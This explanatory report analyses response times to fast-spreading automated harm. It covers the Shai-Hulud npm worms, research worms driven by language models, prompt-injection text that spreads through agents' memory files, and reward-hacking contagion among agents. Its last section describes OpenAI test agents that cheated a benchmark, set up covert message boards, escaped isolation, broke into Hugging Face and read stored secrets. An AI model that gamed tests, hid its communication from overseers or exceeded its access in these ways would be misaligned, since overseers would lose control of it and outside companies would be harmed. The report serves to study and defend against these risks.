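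The Windows limit needed no such means, because the delay ended by itself. This allowed it to act on weak evidence. Suppose that an alarm is correct with probability p, that acting on a correct alarm prevents harm H, and that acting on a false one causes harm C. Acting without waiting for a person is worthwhile on average if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C/(C + H).

The alarm has to be right only about one time in 100 if a mistaken action does a hundredth of the harm that a correct one prevents, but 99 times in 100 if a mistaken action does a hundred times as much harm as a correct one prevents. The harm from a mistake, C, grows with the time it takes to undo the action, and some of it is permanent. Restoring a hospital's computers after the CrowdStrike failure could not undo the delay to surgeries the hospital had already cancelled.

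This calculation treats each alarm separately, but a faulty rule from a central supplier makes the same mistake on every machine at about the same time. Technicians can easily repair one machine that has quarantined svchost.exe, but not thousands on the same morning. Releasing rules in stages limits how many machines can fail together, but doesn't make the rules more accurate.

### How often automatic actions go wrong

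Welchia and the McAfee and CrowdStrike updates are well known because they caused trouble. When an antivirus program correctly quarantines a virus, hardly anyone hears about it. These three cases can therefore show how mistakes spread and how hard they are to repair, but not how common they are.

It would help to know how often the automatic actions were correct, but none of the companies involved seems to have published a rate. Meyers wrote in his testimony that CrowdStrike's updates had protected customers against millions of threats over ten years. Calculating a rate from this would also require the number of harmless programs Falcon had blocked.

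At ten to twelve content updates a day, CrowdStrike would release about 4,000 in a year and 40,000 in ten years. If it kept up that pace for the whole decade, roughly one update in 40,000 caused a crash on the scale of 19 July. The 8.5 million crashes average out to about 200 machines per update, although nearly all of the updates presumably crashed none.

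## Shai-Hulud, 2025–2026: a worm in a software registry

Most JavaScript programs use packages, ready-made pieces of software that developers download from an online registry called npm. One command installs a package and all the packages it depends on, and each can run a script during installation. GitHub, which also hosts source code, runs the registry. In September 2025, a worm named Shai-Hulud, after the giant sandworms in *Dune*, began spreading through npm.

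A developer's software often publishes new versions of a package using a token, which works like a password. According to Akamai, the worm stole such a token, listed every package the token could publish, and republished each one with malicious code inside. Anyone who installed one of the new versions ran the worm on their own machine, where it looked for more tokens. It also copied other passwords and keys and posted them in public GitHub repositories, which are online folders of source code.

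The worm could infect dozens of packages within minutes of finding a token. But it reached a new machine only when a person or an automated build system installed an infected package, so its outbreaks took hours.

### The outbreaks of 2025

An attacker altered the first package at about 17:58 UTC on 14 September, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). GitHub received its first report the same day, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). The company removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm, a form of content filtering. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025), a government alert, reported over 180 infected packages. GitHub's figure may be higher because it counted each version separately.

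The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued its alert, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), on 23 September, nine days after the first infection. GitHub has not published the times when it received the first report, removed the packages or began blocking uploads, so outsiders cannot calculate its reaction time.

A larger outbreak followed on 24 November. Eriksen's *Shai Hulud Launches Second Supply-Chain Attack* explained that this version could use each token to infect up to 100 packages instead of 20. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796 infected packages and estimated that the worm had stolen data from more than 500 GitHub users. If the worm found no usable credentials, it tried to delete the user's files.

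Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) estimated that only 23 percent of infections were on developers' own machines. Most of the others were on build systems, which install packages automatically.

### The variants of 2026

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from the TanStack project in six minutes (Linsley 2026, *Postmortem*). An outside researcher noticed within 20 minutes. Centraleyes' *The TanStack Breach and the Fragility of Trusted Code* reports that the wider campaign reached more than 160 packages on npm and PyPI, the Python registry, and affected two OpenAI employees' devices.

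ChainDrop, a descendant of the November worm, began to spread on 4 August, starting with keyv, a package with more than 150 million downloads a week. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 444 infected packages in under four hours. That is an average doubling time of about 26 minutes, close to Code Red's, although the growth came in jumps. One company, ServiceTitan, accounted for 141 of the packages.

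Other counts range from 79 verified package names to at least 868 packages, according to The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026). Chainguard warned in *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* that nobody had published a complete, verified list.

ChainDrop also got around trusted publishing, a defence that GitHub had promoted after the first outbreak. This method gives a project's build system a short-lived credential for each release, so there is no long-lasting token to steal. In August the attacker took over the GitHub account of keyv's maintainer and used the project's own build system to publish the worm with a valid certificate of origin. Likhith pointed out that such a certificate proves which code the system built, but not that anybody authorised it.

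*Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that npm's scanner missed a payload in four releases in September, even though researchers had already documented it. Another variant infected the Tensorlake package on 8 October.

### Two timelines

The November and August outbreaks have the most complete public records. The table combines times from Eriksen, Datadog Security Labs and Likhith. It also includes times for one victim, the AsyncAPI project, from Padhy's *Shai-Hulud*.

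| Event (UTC) | 24 November 2025 | 4 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First infected package | 03:16 | 09:35 |
| First outside report or public alarm on record | 10:02 | 10:17 |
| First removal by npm on record | 11:46 | 10:39 |
| Last newly infected package on record | about 18:00 | 13:20 |
| Time from first package to first removal by npm | 8 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 4 minutes |

In November, most of the delay came before anyone told AsyncAPI. Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, found the worm on Monday morning in a queue of automatic alerts. After he reported it at 10:02, AsyncAPI took 40 minutes to start cancelling its tokens and another 16 to tell npm, which removed the packages 48 minutes later. After a second attack on the project in July 2026, AsyncAPI cancelled its tokens within ten minutes of an outside warning.

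The software company Postman noticed the November worm without outside help, but too late to stop it from infecting the company's packages. Chehab reports in *Root Cause Analysis* that a build system installed an infected AsyncAPI package at 05:00 UTC. Within about fifteen minutes, the worm had published infected versions of 17 Postman packages. Staff noticed at 08:05 and cancelled the token the worm had used at 08:32, three hours after it had finished publishing those packages.

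Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) found that 27 minutes before the first infected release of the August outbreak, a comment posted from the maintainer's account warned against publishing anything until someone had investigated. A scanner run by Likhith's company, StepSecurity, began flagging infected packages at 09:40, an hour before npm's first removal. At about 11:15, npm restored a safe version of keyv.

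The end time of the August outbreak is uncertain. The count of 444 packages stops at 13:20, but Likhith wrote at 18:10 that the number was still rising and that npm still installed two infected releases by default. The times when npm's own scanner first flagged each outbreak and when npm began blocking the worm's uploads are also not public. Datadog Security Labs only inferred that npm might have begun blocking uploads in November, because there were no new infections after 18:00.

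### What the registry could undo

Slammer's copies travelled directly between machines, so thousands of network operators had to block them separately. Shai-Hulud spread mainly through a single registry, npm, and removing an infected release there protected everyone who had not yet installed it. Wiz saw the number of new repositories of stolen data fall sharply on 24 November as the victims and npm withdrew infected packages. Two packages accounted for more than 60 percent of the infections, so a few removals made a large difference.

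Package owners could not always withdraw infected packages themselves, because npm does not let them withdraw a package that others depend on. This rule keeps other people's software from suddenly losing a part it needs. In November, AsyncAPI therefore had to wait for npm, as did Postman for four of its 17 packages. Postman has given both 11:30 and 15:56 UTC as the time the last infected version came down. The earlier time fits its statement that the packages were available for about six hours.

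Other copies were outside npm's control. In September, Safety's *"Shai-Hulud" NPM attack runs malicious GitHub Action* reported new infections 17 hours after release, partly from cached packages. In November, an automatic mirror copied an infected release into Maven Central, a registry for Java. ChainDrop added files to source-code repositories, and these files could start the worm when a developer opened the project in an editor or in Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

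Removing a package also does not recover the credentials it has stolen. The November worm infected the computer of an engineer at the software company Trigger.dev about 16 hours after the first infected PostHog packages appeared. An attacker used the engineer's GitHub account for 17 hours before starting to overwrite the company's code. Colleagues noticed within five minutes and cut off the account four minutes later, but by then the attacker had damaged 199 branches (separate lines of work on the code), which took seven hours to restore.

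Wiz found that more than 60 percent of the leaked npm tokens still worked a week after the November outbreak. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warned that attackers could save stolen tokens and start a new outbreak weeks or months later.

Cancelling a token quickly can cause damage. ChainDrop installed a program that checked whether the stolen GitHub token still worked and ran the attacker's code if it did not. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) therefore advises against the usual practice of cancelling tokens first. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that the October variant deletes the user's home directory when the token stops working. An automatic system that cancelled every leaked token within seconds could have set off this code on many machines at once. But the attacker can use the token until it is cancelled,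 so responders have to find and remove the monitoring program quickly.

### People in the removal process

GitHub scans every new npm release for malware, but a person confirms each detection before the company acts. Developers publish more than 30,000 packages a day, and hundreds of them contain malicious code. GitHub argues that even a 1 percent false-positive rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases daily.

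Suppose 300 packages a day are malicious and the scanner catches them all. With about 300 false alarms as well, about half of all alarms are correct. Acting on them automatically is then worthwhile on average if a mistaken action does less harm than a correct one prevents. That would be hard to guarantee if npm removed packages permanently. But npm could hold a suspicious new release for a few hours while a person checked it, and users could keep installing the previous version. A mistake would then usually do much less harm, unless the release contained an urgent fix.

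Since May 2026, GitHub has let package owners require a person to approve each release with a second login step before it becomes public. Nobody can install the release until then, so the approval can take hours without helping the worm. But the protection is optional. GitHub is also rolling out a version of npm that runs installation scripts only if the user has approved them, which would block the worm's usual way of starting.

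### Waiting before installing a release

Users can also protect themselves by not installing a release until it has been public for some time. This gives researchers a chance to find malicious code and the registry a chance to remove it. Like the virus throttle, a waiting period delays harmless activity without blocking it. Unlike the throttle, which mainly protected other people's machines, it protects the user who adopts it, even if few others do.

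Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates to the packages in a project, has by default waited three days after a release before proposing it, according to GitHub. The wait applies only to these proposals, so a developer or build system that installs packages directly may still get a release that is only hours old, as happened at Postman.

Version 10 of pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, can refuse to install package versions below a minimum age, but users have to turn this on. After its break-in, Trigger.dev set the minimum to three days. PostHog also adopted a minimum age, according to ilert, and Postman planned to. There seem to be no public figures for how many developers use such a setting.

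A three-day wait would have avoided the infected releases whose removal times are known. AsyncAPI's infected packages were up for about eight and a half hours and keyv's for less than two, so one day would have been enough.

A waiting period can also delay security fixes. Dependabot therefore proposes security updates immediately, but only if GitHub knows that they fix a security flaw. pnpm lets users exempt packages by name, but somebody has to know about the urgent fix first. Three more days matter little for most flaws, since owners often take weeks to patch, but they matter much more if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

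The 2026 outbreaks suggest that malicious code would still be discovered if everyone waited to install new releases, because scanners can examine a release before ordinary users install it. StepSecurity flagged ChainDrop's releases within minutes of publication, and one of its researchers reported the TanStack attack within 20 minutes. While everyone waited, the worm would also have no new machines to steal tokens from.

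The objection is stronger for malware that scanners miss. GitHub notes that these payloads often activate only under certain conditions, so a test machine may show nothing unusual. If everyone waited exactly three days, the release would become available to all users at once, with no earlier victims to raise the alarm. Varying the wait between users would avoid this, but those with the shortest waits would take most of the risk.

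## Worms driven by language models

Code Red, Slammer and Shai-Hulud repeated steps that a person had written in advance, but a worm that runs a language model can choose its steps as it goes. Researchers have built two kinds in closed test environments. One breaks into computers, as older worms do, but uses the model to work out how. The other is text that gets AI agents to save it and pass it on to other agents.

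### A worm that plans each attack

In June 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, described a worm run by an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The researchers used an unmodified model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory. Their software gave the model tools, a memory and a fixed sequence of steps: study a machine, find a weakness, take full control and start a new copy of the worm there. They withheld the model's name and many details of the software so that others could not easily rebuild it.

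The test network had 33 virtual machines, which stood in for a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. Each had at least one planted weakness, either a published flaw or a common mistake such as a default password. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. Starting from one machine, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 others and took about five days to reach half of the network.

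Most of the worm's attempts failed. Over the 15 runs, it made 954 attempts, found the right weakness in 785, gained full control in 346 and started a working copy in 306, a success rate of 32 percent. The paper says 44 percent of all attempts gained control, but that is the percentage of the 785; the figure for all attempts is 36 percent. The model usually produced a sound plan but wrote faulty code to carry it out. A failure did little to hinder the worm, because another copy could try the same machine again.

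The conditions favoured the worm because every machine was vulnerable and could reach every other, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. On a real network, the worm would have to find the vulnerable machines among many secure ones without setting off alarms. Guan and colleagues cite an earlier assessment of 17 models, in which no model completed an attack against up-to-date defences. Their experiment doesn't contradict that result, since it had no such defences.

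### How much time the worm leaves

Growing from one machine to sixteen takes four doublings. Slammer took 34 seconds to do this. Code Red took about 100 minutes, since its fitted growth curves imply a doubling time of 25 minutes. The language-model worm took about five days, roughly 12,000 times as long as Slammer, because it had to query the model hundreds of times for each target.

People can respond to a worm this slow if they notice it. The test worm infected about three machines a day, so the first machine needed around seven hours to infect a second. According to the blacklisting threshold, administrators would end the outbreak if they disconnected each infected machine within that time. The worm was also easy to spot, because it made regular connections on unusual ports and reused stolen passwords on one machine after another. But the researchers had deliberately given it no way to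 hide. If a worm hid well, the five days could pass before anyone began to respond.

Guan and colleagues expect faster hardware and more efficient models to shorten the time available to respond. Better models would also make fewer failed attempts. The table gives rough estimates of both effects, assuming that a worm's speed depends only on how long each attempt takes and how often attempts succeed.

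| Change to the worm | Time to reach half of the network | Time for the first machine to infect a second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 days | 7 hours |
| Every attempt succeeds | 1.6 days | 2 hours |
| Every attempt succeeds and takes a tenth of the time | 4 hours | 14 minutes |
| Every attempt succeeds and takes a hundredth of the time | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

After Code Red, researchers concluded that administrators could not routinely intervene in less than 24 hours. A fivefold gain in speed would therefore make this worm too fast for them to stop on a network like the test one. A hundredfold gain is harder because some of the work, such as copying a large model to a new machine, does not speed up when the model runs faster.

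The growth pattern is also uncertain. The number of infected machines rose almost linearly at first rather than doubling at regular intervals. One likely reason is that the growing number of worm copies in each run had to share a fixed supply of computing power, enough for about ten simultaneous requests to the model. A worm that gained a GPU with every few machines it captured could speed up as it spread, but an attacker with a single GPU would start more slowly than the test worm did.

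### No single patch, filter or switch

Owners could stop Slammer with one patch, but a patch closes only one of the language-model worm's routes, because the worm looks for any weakness it can use. It could also exploit flaws that became public after the model's training. Three of the test machines had flaws published in April and May 2026, and the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts using public information about them. Guan and colleagues say that such a worm could start using a new flaw within hours of its publication, whereas owners often take weeks to patch.

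A content filter has the same difficulty, so defenders would have to block infected machines one by one, and they would have much less time to respond, as with any worm whose copies differ. Guan and colleagues have more confidence in measures that are already working when the worm arrives. A company can divide its network so that each machine reaches only a few others, and can require a new identity check for every access.

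An AI company could not turn the worm off, because the model runs on captured machines. The worm is also decentralized. Copies on machines without a GPU send their queries to a copy on a machine that has one, and switch to another such copy if the first fails.

However, the main runs did not test this resilience. The researchers had only 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so they ran the model for every copy of the worm on one shared pool. Each request travelled back through the chain of infected machines to the first one, and disconnecting that machine would presumably have left every copy without a model. In a separate test, the researchers gave the worm full control of machines with their own GPUs, and it set up a working model on them in 22 of 32 attempts. An outbreak could therefore plausibly continue after losing its first machines, but nobody has demonstrated this. Defenders could also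 start by checking machines with a GPU large enough to run the model, because few ordinary machines have one.

In *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that people may need to release their own AI agents onto the Internet to act as "white blood cells" against hostile ones. Such agents could work as fast as the worm and adapt to it. But Clark did not say who would control them or whose machines they could enter, and Welchia did much of its damage by searching for machines to repair. An agent that plans its own steps would be harder to predict than Welchia. Guan and colleagues saw their worm rewrite its own code several times after failed attempts, and they relied on containment outside the machines it could control. They propose that organisations use the same abilities more safely by running AI agents against their own networks to find weaknesses before an attacker does.

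### Instructions that spread between agents

An AI agent may read messages from strangers and keep notes for later sessions. If a message gets the agent to save the message's text and send it on, the text can spread like a worm without breaking into any machine.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), first posted as *ClawWorm*, tested this on OpenClaw, a free program that runs an AI agent on its owner's machine. About 40,000 copies of OpenClaw were active in April 2026. The agent reads its standing instructions from text files at the start of each session and can edit those files. The worm's text goes into them, so the agent later treats it as if the owner had written it.

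The researchers ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network with five models. They counted a trial as a success only if an agent saved the text, acted on it after a restart and passed it on. The infected agent could try up to three times to persuade each target. The success rate was 63 percent overall, ranging from 40 percent for Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent for MiniMax-M2.5. The rates were between 22 and 62 percent on the first attempt alone.

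The attack succeeded in 82 percent of trials when it arrived through an add-on for the agent, but in just over half when it came through a web page or a direct message. In tests that followed the worm through at most five agents in a row, the add-on version passed through 4.8 agents on average and the direct message through 3.0. Each agent reworded the message a little, and it gradually became vaguer and less commanding.

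Zhang and colleagues also projected the worm's spread among 40,000 agents. They assumed that every infected agent meets five others in each "interaction cycle" and infects between two and four of them, depending on the language model. With MiniMax-M2.5, the worm approaches its peak in seven or eight cycles. They concluded that cleaning infected agents alone could not prevent a large outbreak, because the worm persisted even if operators cleaned half of the infected agents in every cycle.

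Their equations do allow cleaning to work if it is fast enough. If an agent meets k others per cycle and infects a share s of them, the number of infected agents grows by a factor of 1 + ks. The outbreak then dies out if operators clean more than

1 − 1/(1 + ks)

of the infected agents in each cycle. This comes to 67 percent for Kimi-K2.5 and 81 percent for MiniMax-M2.5. Whether people could keep up depends on how long a cycle lasts, and the projection does not give it a length in hours or minutes.

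Many agents wake up on a timer to look for unfinished work. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, found that an infected agent can then post the worm's text without being asked, so the timer could determine how fast the worm spreads. In their tests, the text spread through a chain of three agents with no human action after the first message. It did so on three agent programs, which they did not name, and from one program to another.

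Zha and Wang argue that a worm could reach every connected agent within minutes if the timers are short. They base this on the design of the timers and report no measured times. With a 30-minute timer, a worm could take up to an hour and a half to spread through a chain of three agents, which might give operators time to step in. With a one-minute timer, it would take about three minutes.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, examined a milder kind of infection, in which agents persuade each other to adopt a belief. Six agents worked on a shared coding project. One was instructed to promote a cause, such as protecting whales or giving AI systems power over humans, and could only send messages to the others. At the end, a separate model read each agent's memory file and counted the agent as infected only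 if the file clearly advocated the cause.

A love of whales spread more easily among the agents than a belief in AI supremacy. The harmful belief in AI supremacy took hold among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Both beliefs spread poorly when the first agent could reach the group only through one other agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues called the risk "real but currently limited", since the messages that spread these beliefs take effort to develop and often fail when the model or the arrangement of agents changes.

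### Defences against worms made of text

The easiest defence is to warn agents in their instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune. When Zhang and colleagues tested warnings across four models, the most specific one only reduced the attack's success rate from 65 to 37 percent. Their worm's text looked like routine setup instructions, which may be harder to recognise than a plea to adopt a cause. Once an agent had saved the worm, both it and the warning were also in trusted files, and the model often followed whichever gave more concrete steps.

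Restricting the commands an agent can run stopped the worm's harmful action but hardly affected its spread. Agents still passed the worm's text on in 70 percent of trials, compared with 76 percent without the restriction. An operator who watched only for harmful commands would miss the agents that were still spreading the worm.

OpenClaw also has an optional sandbox, which keeps the agent's changes in a temporary space and discards them when the session ends. With the sandbox on, the worm never survived a restart, and no trial succeeded. This defence has no reaction time because it doesn't need to detect anything or wait for a warning. But none of the 82 published configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could analyse had it switched on. Part of the reason is probably that a sandbox also discards changes the owner wanted to keep. Approving an agent's commands by hand is also inconvenient.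 One OpenClaw user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on it, and then went back to an earlier version.

Zha and Wang designed a more selective defence, called RTW-A. It aims to break a chain of three events:

1. Untrusted text goes into a file that the agent keeps.
2. The agent later reads the file.
3. The agent does something risky, such as sending a message or running a command.

RTW-A labels text from outside as untrusted, along with anything the agent writes after reading it. It blocks the agent from reading a labelled file while the agent can still take risky actions. Agents often cannot avoid reading outside messages, so RTW-A removes the agent's ability to take those actions once it has read one. Zha and Wang proved that no worm can complete the chain as long as the system checks every read and never loses a label. They tested the defence on one of the three agent programs, where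 it blocked all of their attacks and ordinary work continued.

The proof depends on correct labelling, and the rule is strict enough to block ordinary email replies, since an agent must read a stranger's message and then send one, which is the sequence RTW-A forbids. Something other than the model must therefore clear the label before the agent can reply. If a person does this, the review delays legitimate replies as well as the worm. The evaluation gives no rate of mistaken blocks, so the main thing left to measure is how often the rule would delay harmless work.

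### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other without any message telling them to. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the fault.

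In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Every agent worked on a problem for five rounds and saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

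The planted cheater cannot explain all of the cheating. It had six neighbours, about 3 percent of the agents that were free to choose, so most of the first 11 percent to cheat had not seen its code. Some probably cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail the test. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. The cheating therefore looks more like an outbreak that began in many places and then spread than one that came from a single source.

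The comparison between neighbours could also mislead, since agents near each other saw similar work. Vaid's smaller experiments give better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating, because they controlled what each agent saw. In one, adding a single accepted cheat to the shared record raised the share of agents that cheated from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9 to 86 percent for the older gpt-4.1.

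The experiment with a reviewer is the most worrying one for containment. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and about a third of the agents that saw it (59 of 172) copied the cheat anyway. Removing the code from view should work better, since agents rarely cheated when the record was empty and they had no promise that passing code would be accepted.

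Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially when they came early. In the networks, cheating reached 12 percent after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30 percent without them. In small teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning if the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 percent if it had. An automatic check that wrongly accepts a cheat can therefore make a later warning much less effective.

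The effect did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model Vaid tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Mixing such agents with more easily influenced ones would presumably slow the spread, much as patched machines slow an ordinary worm.

### Forecasts and warnings

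AI could also help people write worms of the older, faster kind. Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimated this risk for GovAI, a research organisation, in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They focused on worms that destroy or encrypt data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya, which they estimate did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively in 2017. The hardest part of building such a worm is finding what they call an elite exploit, a way to take control of widely used software without the user doing anything.

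A survey conducted between July 2025 and January 2026 asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, how likely a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage would be in 2026 under a hypothetical scenario. In that scenario, an AI model that had no safeguards and that anyone could download let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months.

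| Group | Median estimate without further AI progress | Median estimate with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | about 12% | 41% |
| Superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |

The first column follows from the increases that Halstead and Righetti report, 3.5-fold for the experts and threefold for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' starting point fits history better, because by the report's count only one worm since 2009 has done $10 billion of damage, a rate of about 6 percent a year.

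Caution about these numbers is warranted because only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and Halstead and Righetti themselves found some of the answers implausible. Respondents' estimates of total yearly damage without AI help were about ten times what past worms would suggest. The 41 percent figure also applies only if a condition is met that Halstead and Righetti did not think any public model had met. But the survey came before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was far better at developing exploits than earlier models. The median expert had expected the condition to be met by 2031 and the median superforecaster by 2029, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

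Halstead and Righetti expect the danger to be greatest soon after a more capable model comes out. AI helps attackers write exploits and vendors write patches, but it helps less with getting patches installed. They think it plausible that 90 percent of machines running widely used software are patched within two weeks to three months. Until then, an attacker with a new exploit could release a worm that spreads at network speed. Because the worm would not have to consult a model for each target, people would not have the extra time to respond that Guan and colleagues' worm allowed. In the longer run, vendors may gain more than attackers by using AI to find flaws before they release their software.

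On 13 October 2026, Anthropic researchers warned of a different danger, that small AI models could copy themselves onto devices such as smart televisions and household appliances (CBS News, *"AI worms" may soon be able to self-replicate and infect smart devices*). Barrett (2026) reported in *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* that this might be only months away.

Guan and colleagues' results support part of this warning. Their worm took over simulated smart devices, but its model needed a GPU with 80 GB of memory, far more than a television has, so copies on small devices had to send their queries to a model running elsewhere. A worm that ran entirely on such devices would need a much smaller model that could still plan attacks. It might be slow, but households are unlikely to check their televisions for infection, so it could have weeks to spread before anyone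 responded.

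## The July 2026 OpenAI agent break-in and the time needed to stop it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI's own machines, so one company could have stopped them all. OpenAI began stopping them on 19 July, more than eleven days after they had reached the Internet and six days after Hugging Face had locked them out.

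The reaction time to an incident like this has three parts. The detection delay lasts from the start of the harmful activity to the first alert, the decision delay from the alert to an order to stop, and the execution delay from the order until the agents stop.

### A test the agents tried to cheat

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must attack a program through one particular flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and many of those are probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they all downloaded software from a shared server, and they found that they could leave each other messages there.

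OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research to investigate on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and nearly all the others ran GPT-5.6 Sol. In a sample of 100 attackers, around 60 were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

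The agents gained administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private source code. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with tests like ExploitGym.

The evidence is better for the agents' behaviour than for OpenAI's response. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' messages and reasoning, although they relied heavily on error-prone AI models to analyse so much material. OpenAI's response was outside the agreed scope of their investigation, so the information on the timing of that response comes from OpenAI alone.

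### How far it resembled a worm

Schneier asked how the incident differed from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. One large difference is that the agents did not copy themselves. OpenAI started every one of them, and what spread was participation in the message board and the attack. The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's machines and left a control program there, but the language models stayed on OpenAI's computers.

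The first message on the main board appeared at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues counted 53 agents posting three hours later and 76 after six hours. Growth from one agent to 53 in three hours means the number doubled about every 31 minutes, a pace similar to Code Red's, but it grew by less than half in the next three hours. Agents usually joined because they came across the board while searching the server, so a contact rate can't be calculated from this growth as it can for a worm. The growth also depended on how many agents OpenAI had running, and more joined when the company launched new batches on 10 and 11 July.

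The attack itself spread more like an infection. Early on 11 July, about 20 percent of the agents on the board were targeting Hugging Face. Then one agent found a way to read files from a Hugging Face server, and another posted a working version for everyone. Participation rose above 90 percent, with the largest number joining between 08:00 and 09:00. In Vaid's experiments, agents similarly copied a cheat after seeing it succeed.

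The message board also came back after OpenAI had removed an earlier version. The company took the shared server offline on 5 July and replaced it early the next day, which erased the agents' messages. Testing resumed on 7 July. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00, and agents were writing to the new server by 16:01 on 8 July, 19 hours later. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board was available, and later found that agents had learned during training to improvise such channels. Erasing the messages therefore left the weakness in place, as restarting a machine infected with Code Red did.

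### From the first message to the halt

The times below are from OpenAI's report, except the date of the lockout at Hugging Face, which comes from Wijk and colleagues.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May, 17:06 | An agent posts the first message to other agents |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the board and forbidden Internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
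| 5 July | OpenAI takes the shared server offline |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the Internet through the replacement server |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents begin writing messages on the replacement server |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production machine discloses internal data to an agent |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
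| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

People at OpenAI knew about some of this activity long before the attack. The report does not say what the team did about the agent it observed in late May. In June, responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff let the run continue. After the server failed in July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

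A faster way to stop the agents would not have helped in June, because the staff decided against stopping them. Ending that run might not have prevented the later attack either, since OpenAI started new runs on 7 July. A thorough investigation of the board in June could have prevented more.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with finding the break-in but gives no hour for the first alert. The account therefore doesn't show how much of the delay went to detecting the break-in and how much to deciding what to do. About two thirds of the agents' known actions took place on 11 and 12 July, a weekend, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

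The attack had weakened before the lockout. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues could not establish the cause, but thought an outside process had probably ended the runs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that this was not a response to the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

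### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the agents was about agents breaking into the company's own research systems, and at first nobody connected this with the attack on Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. One agent completed its assigned task three minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

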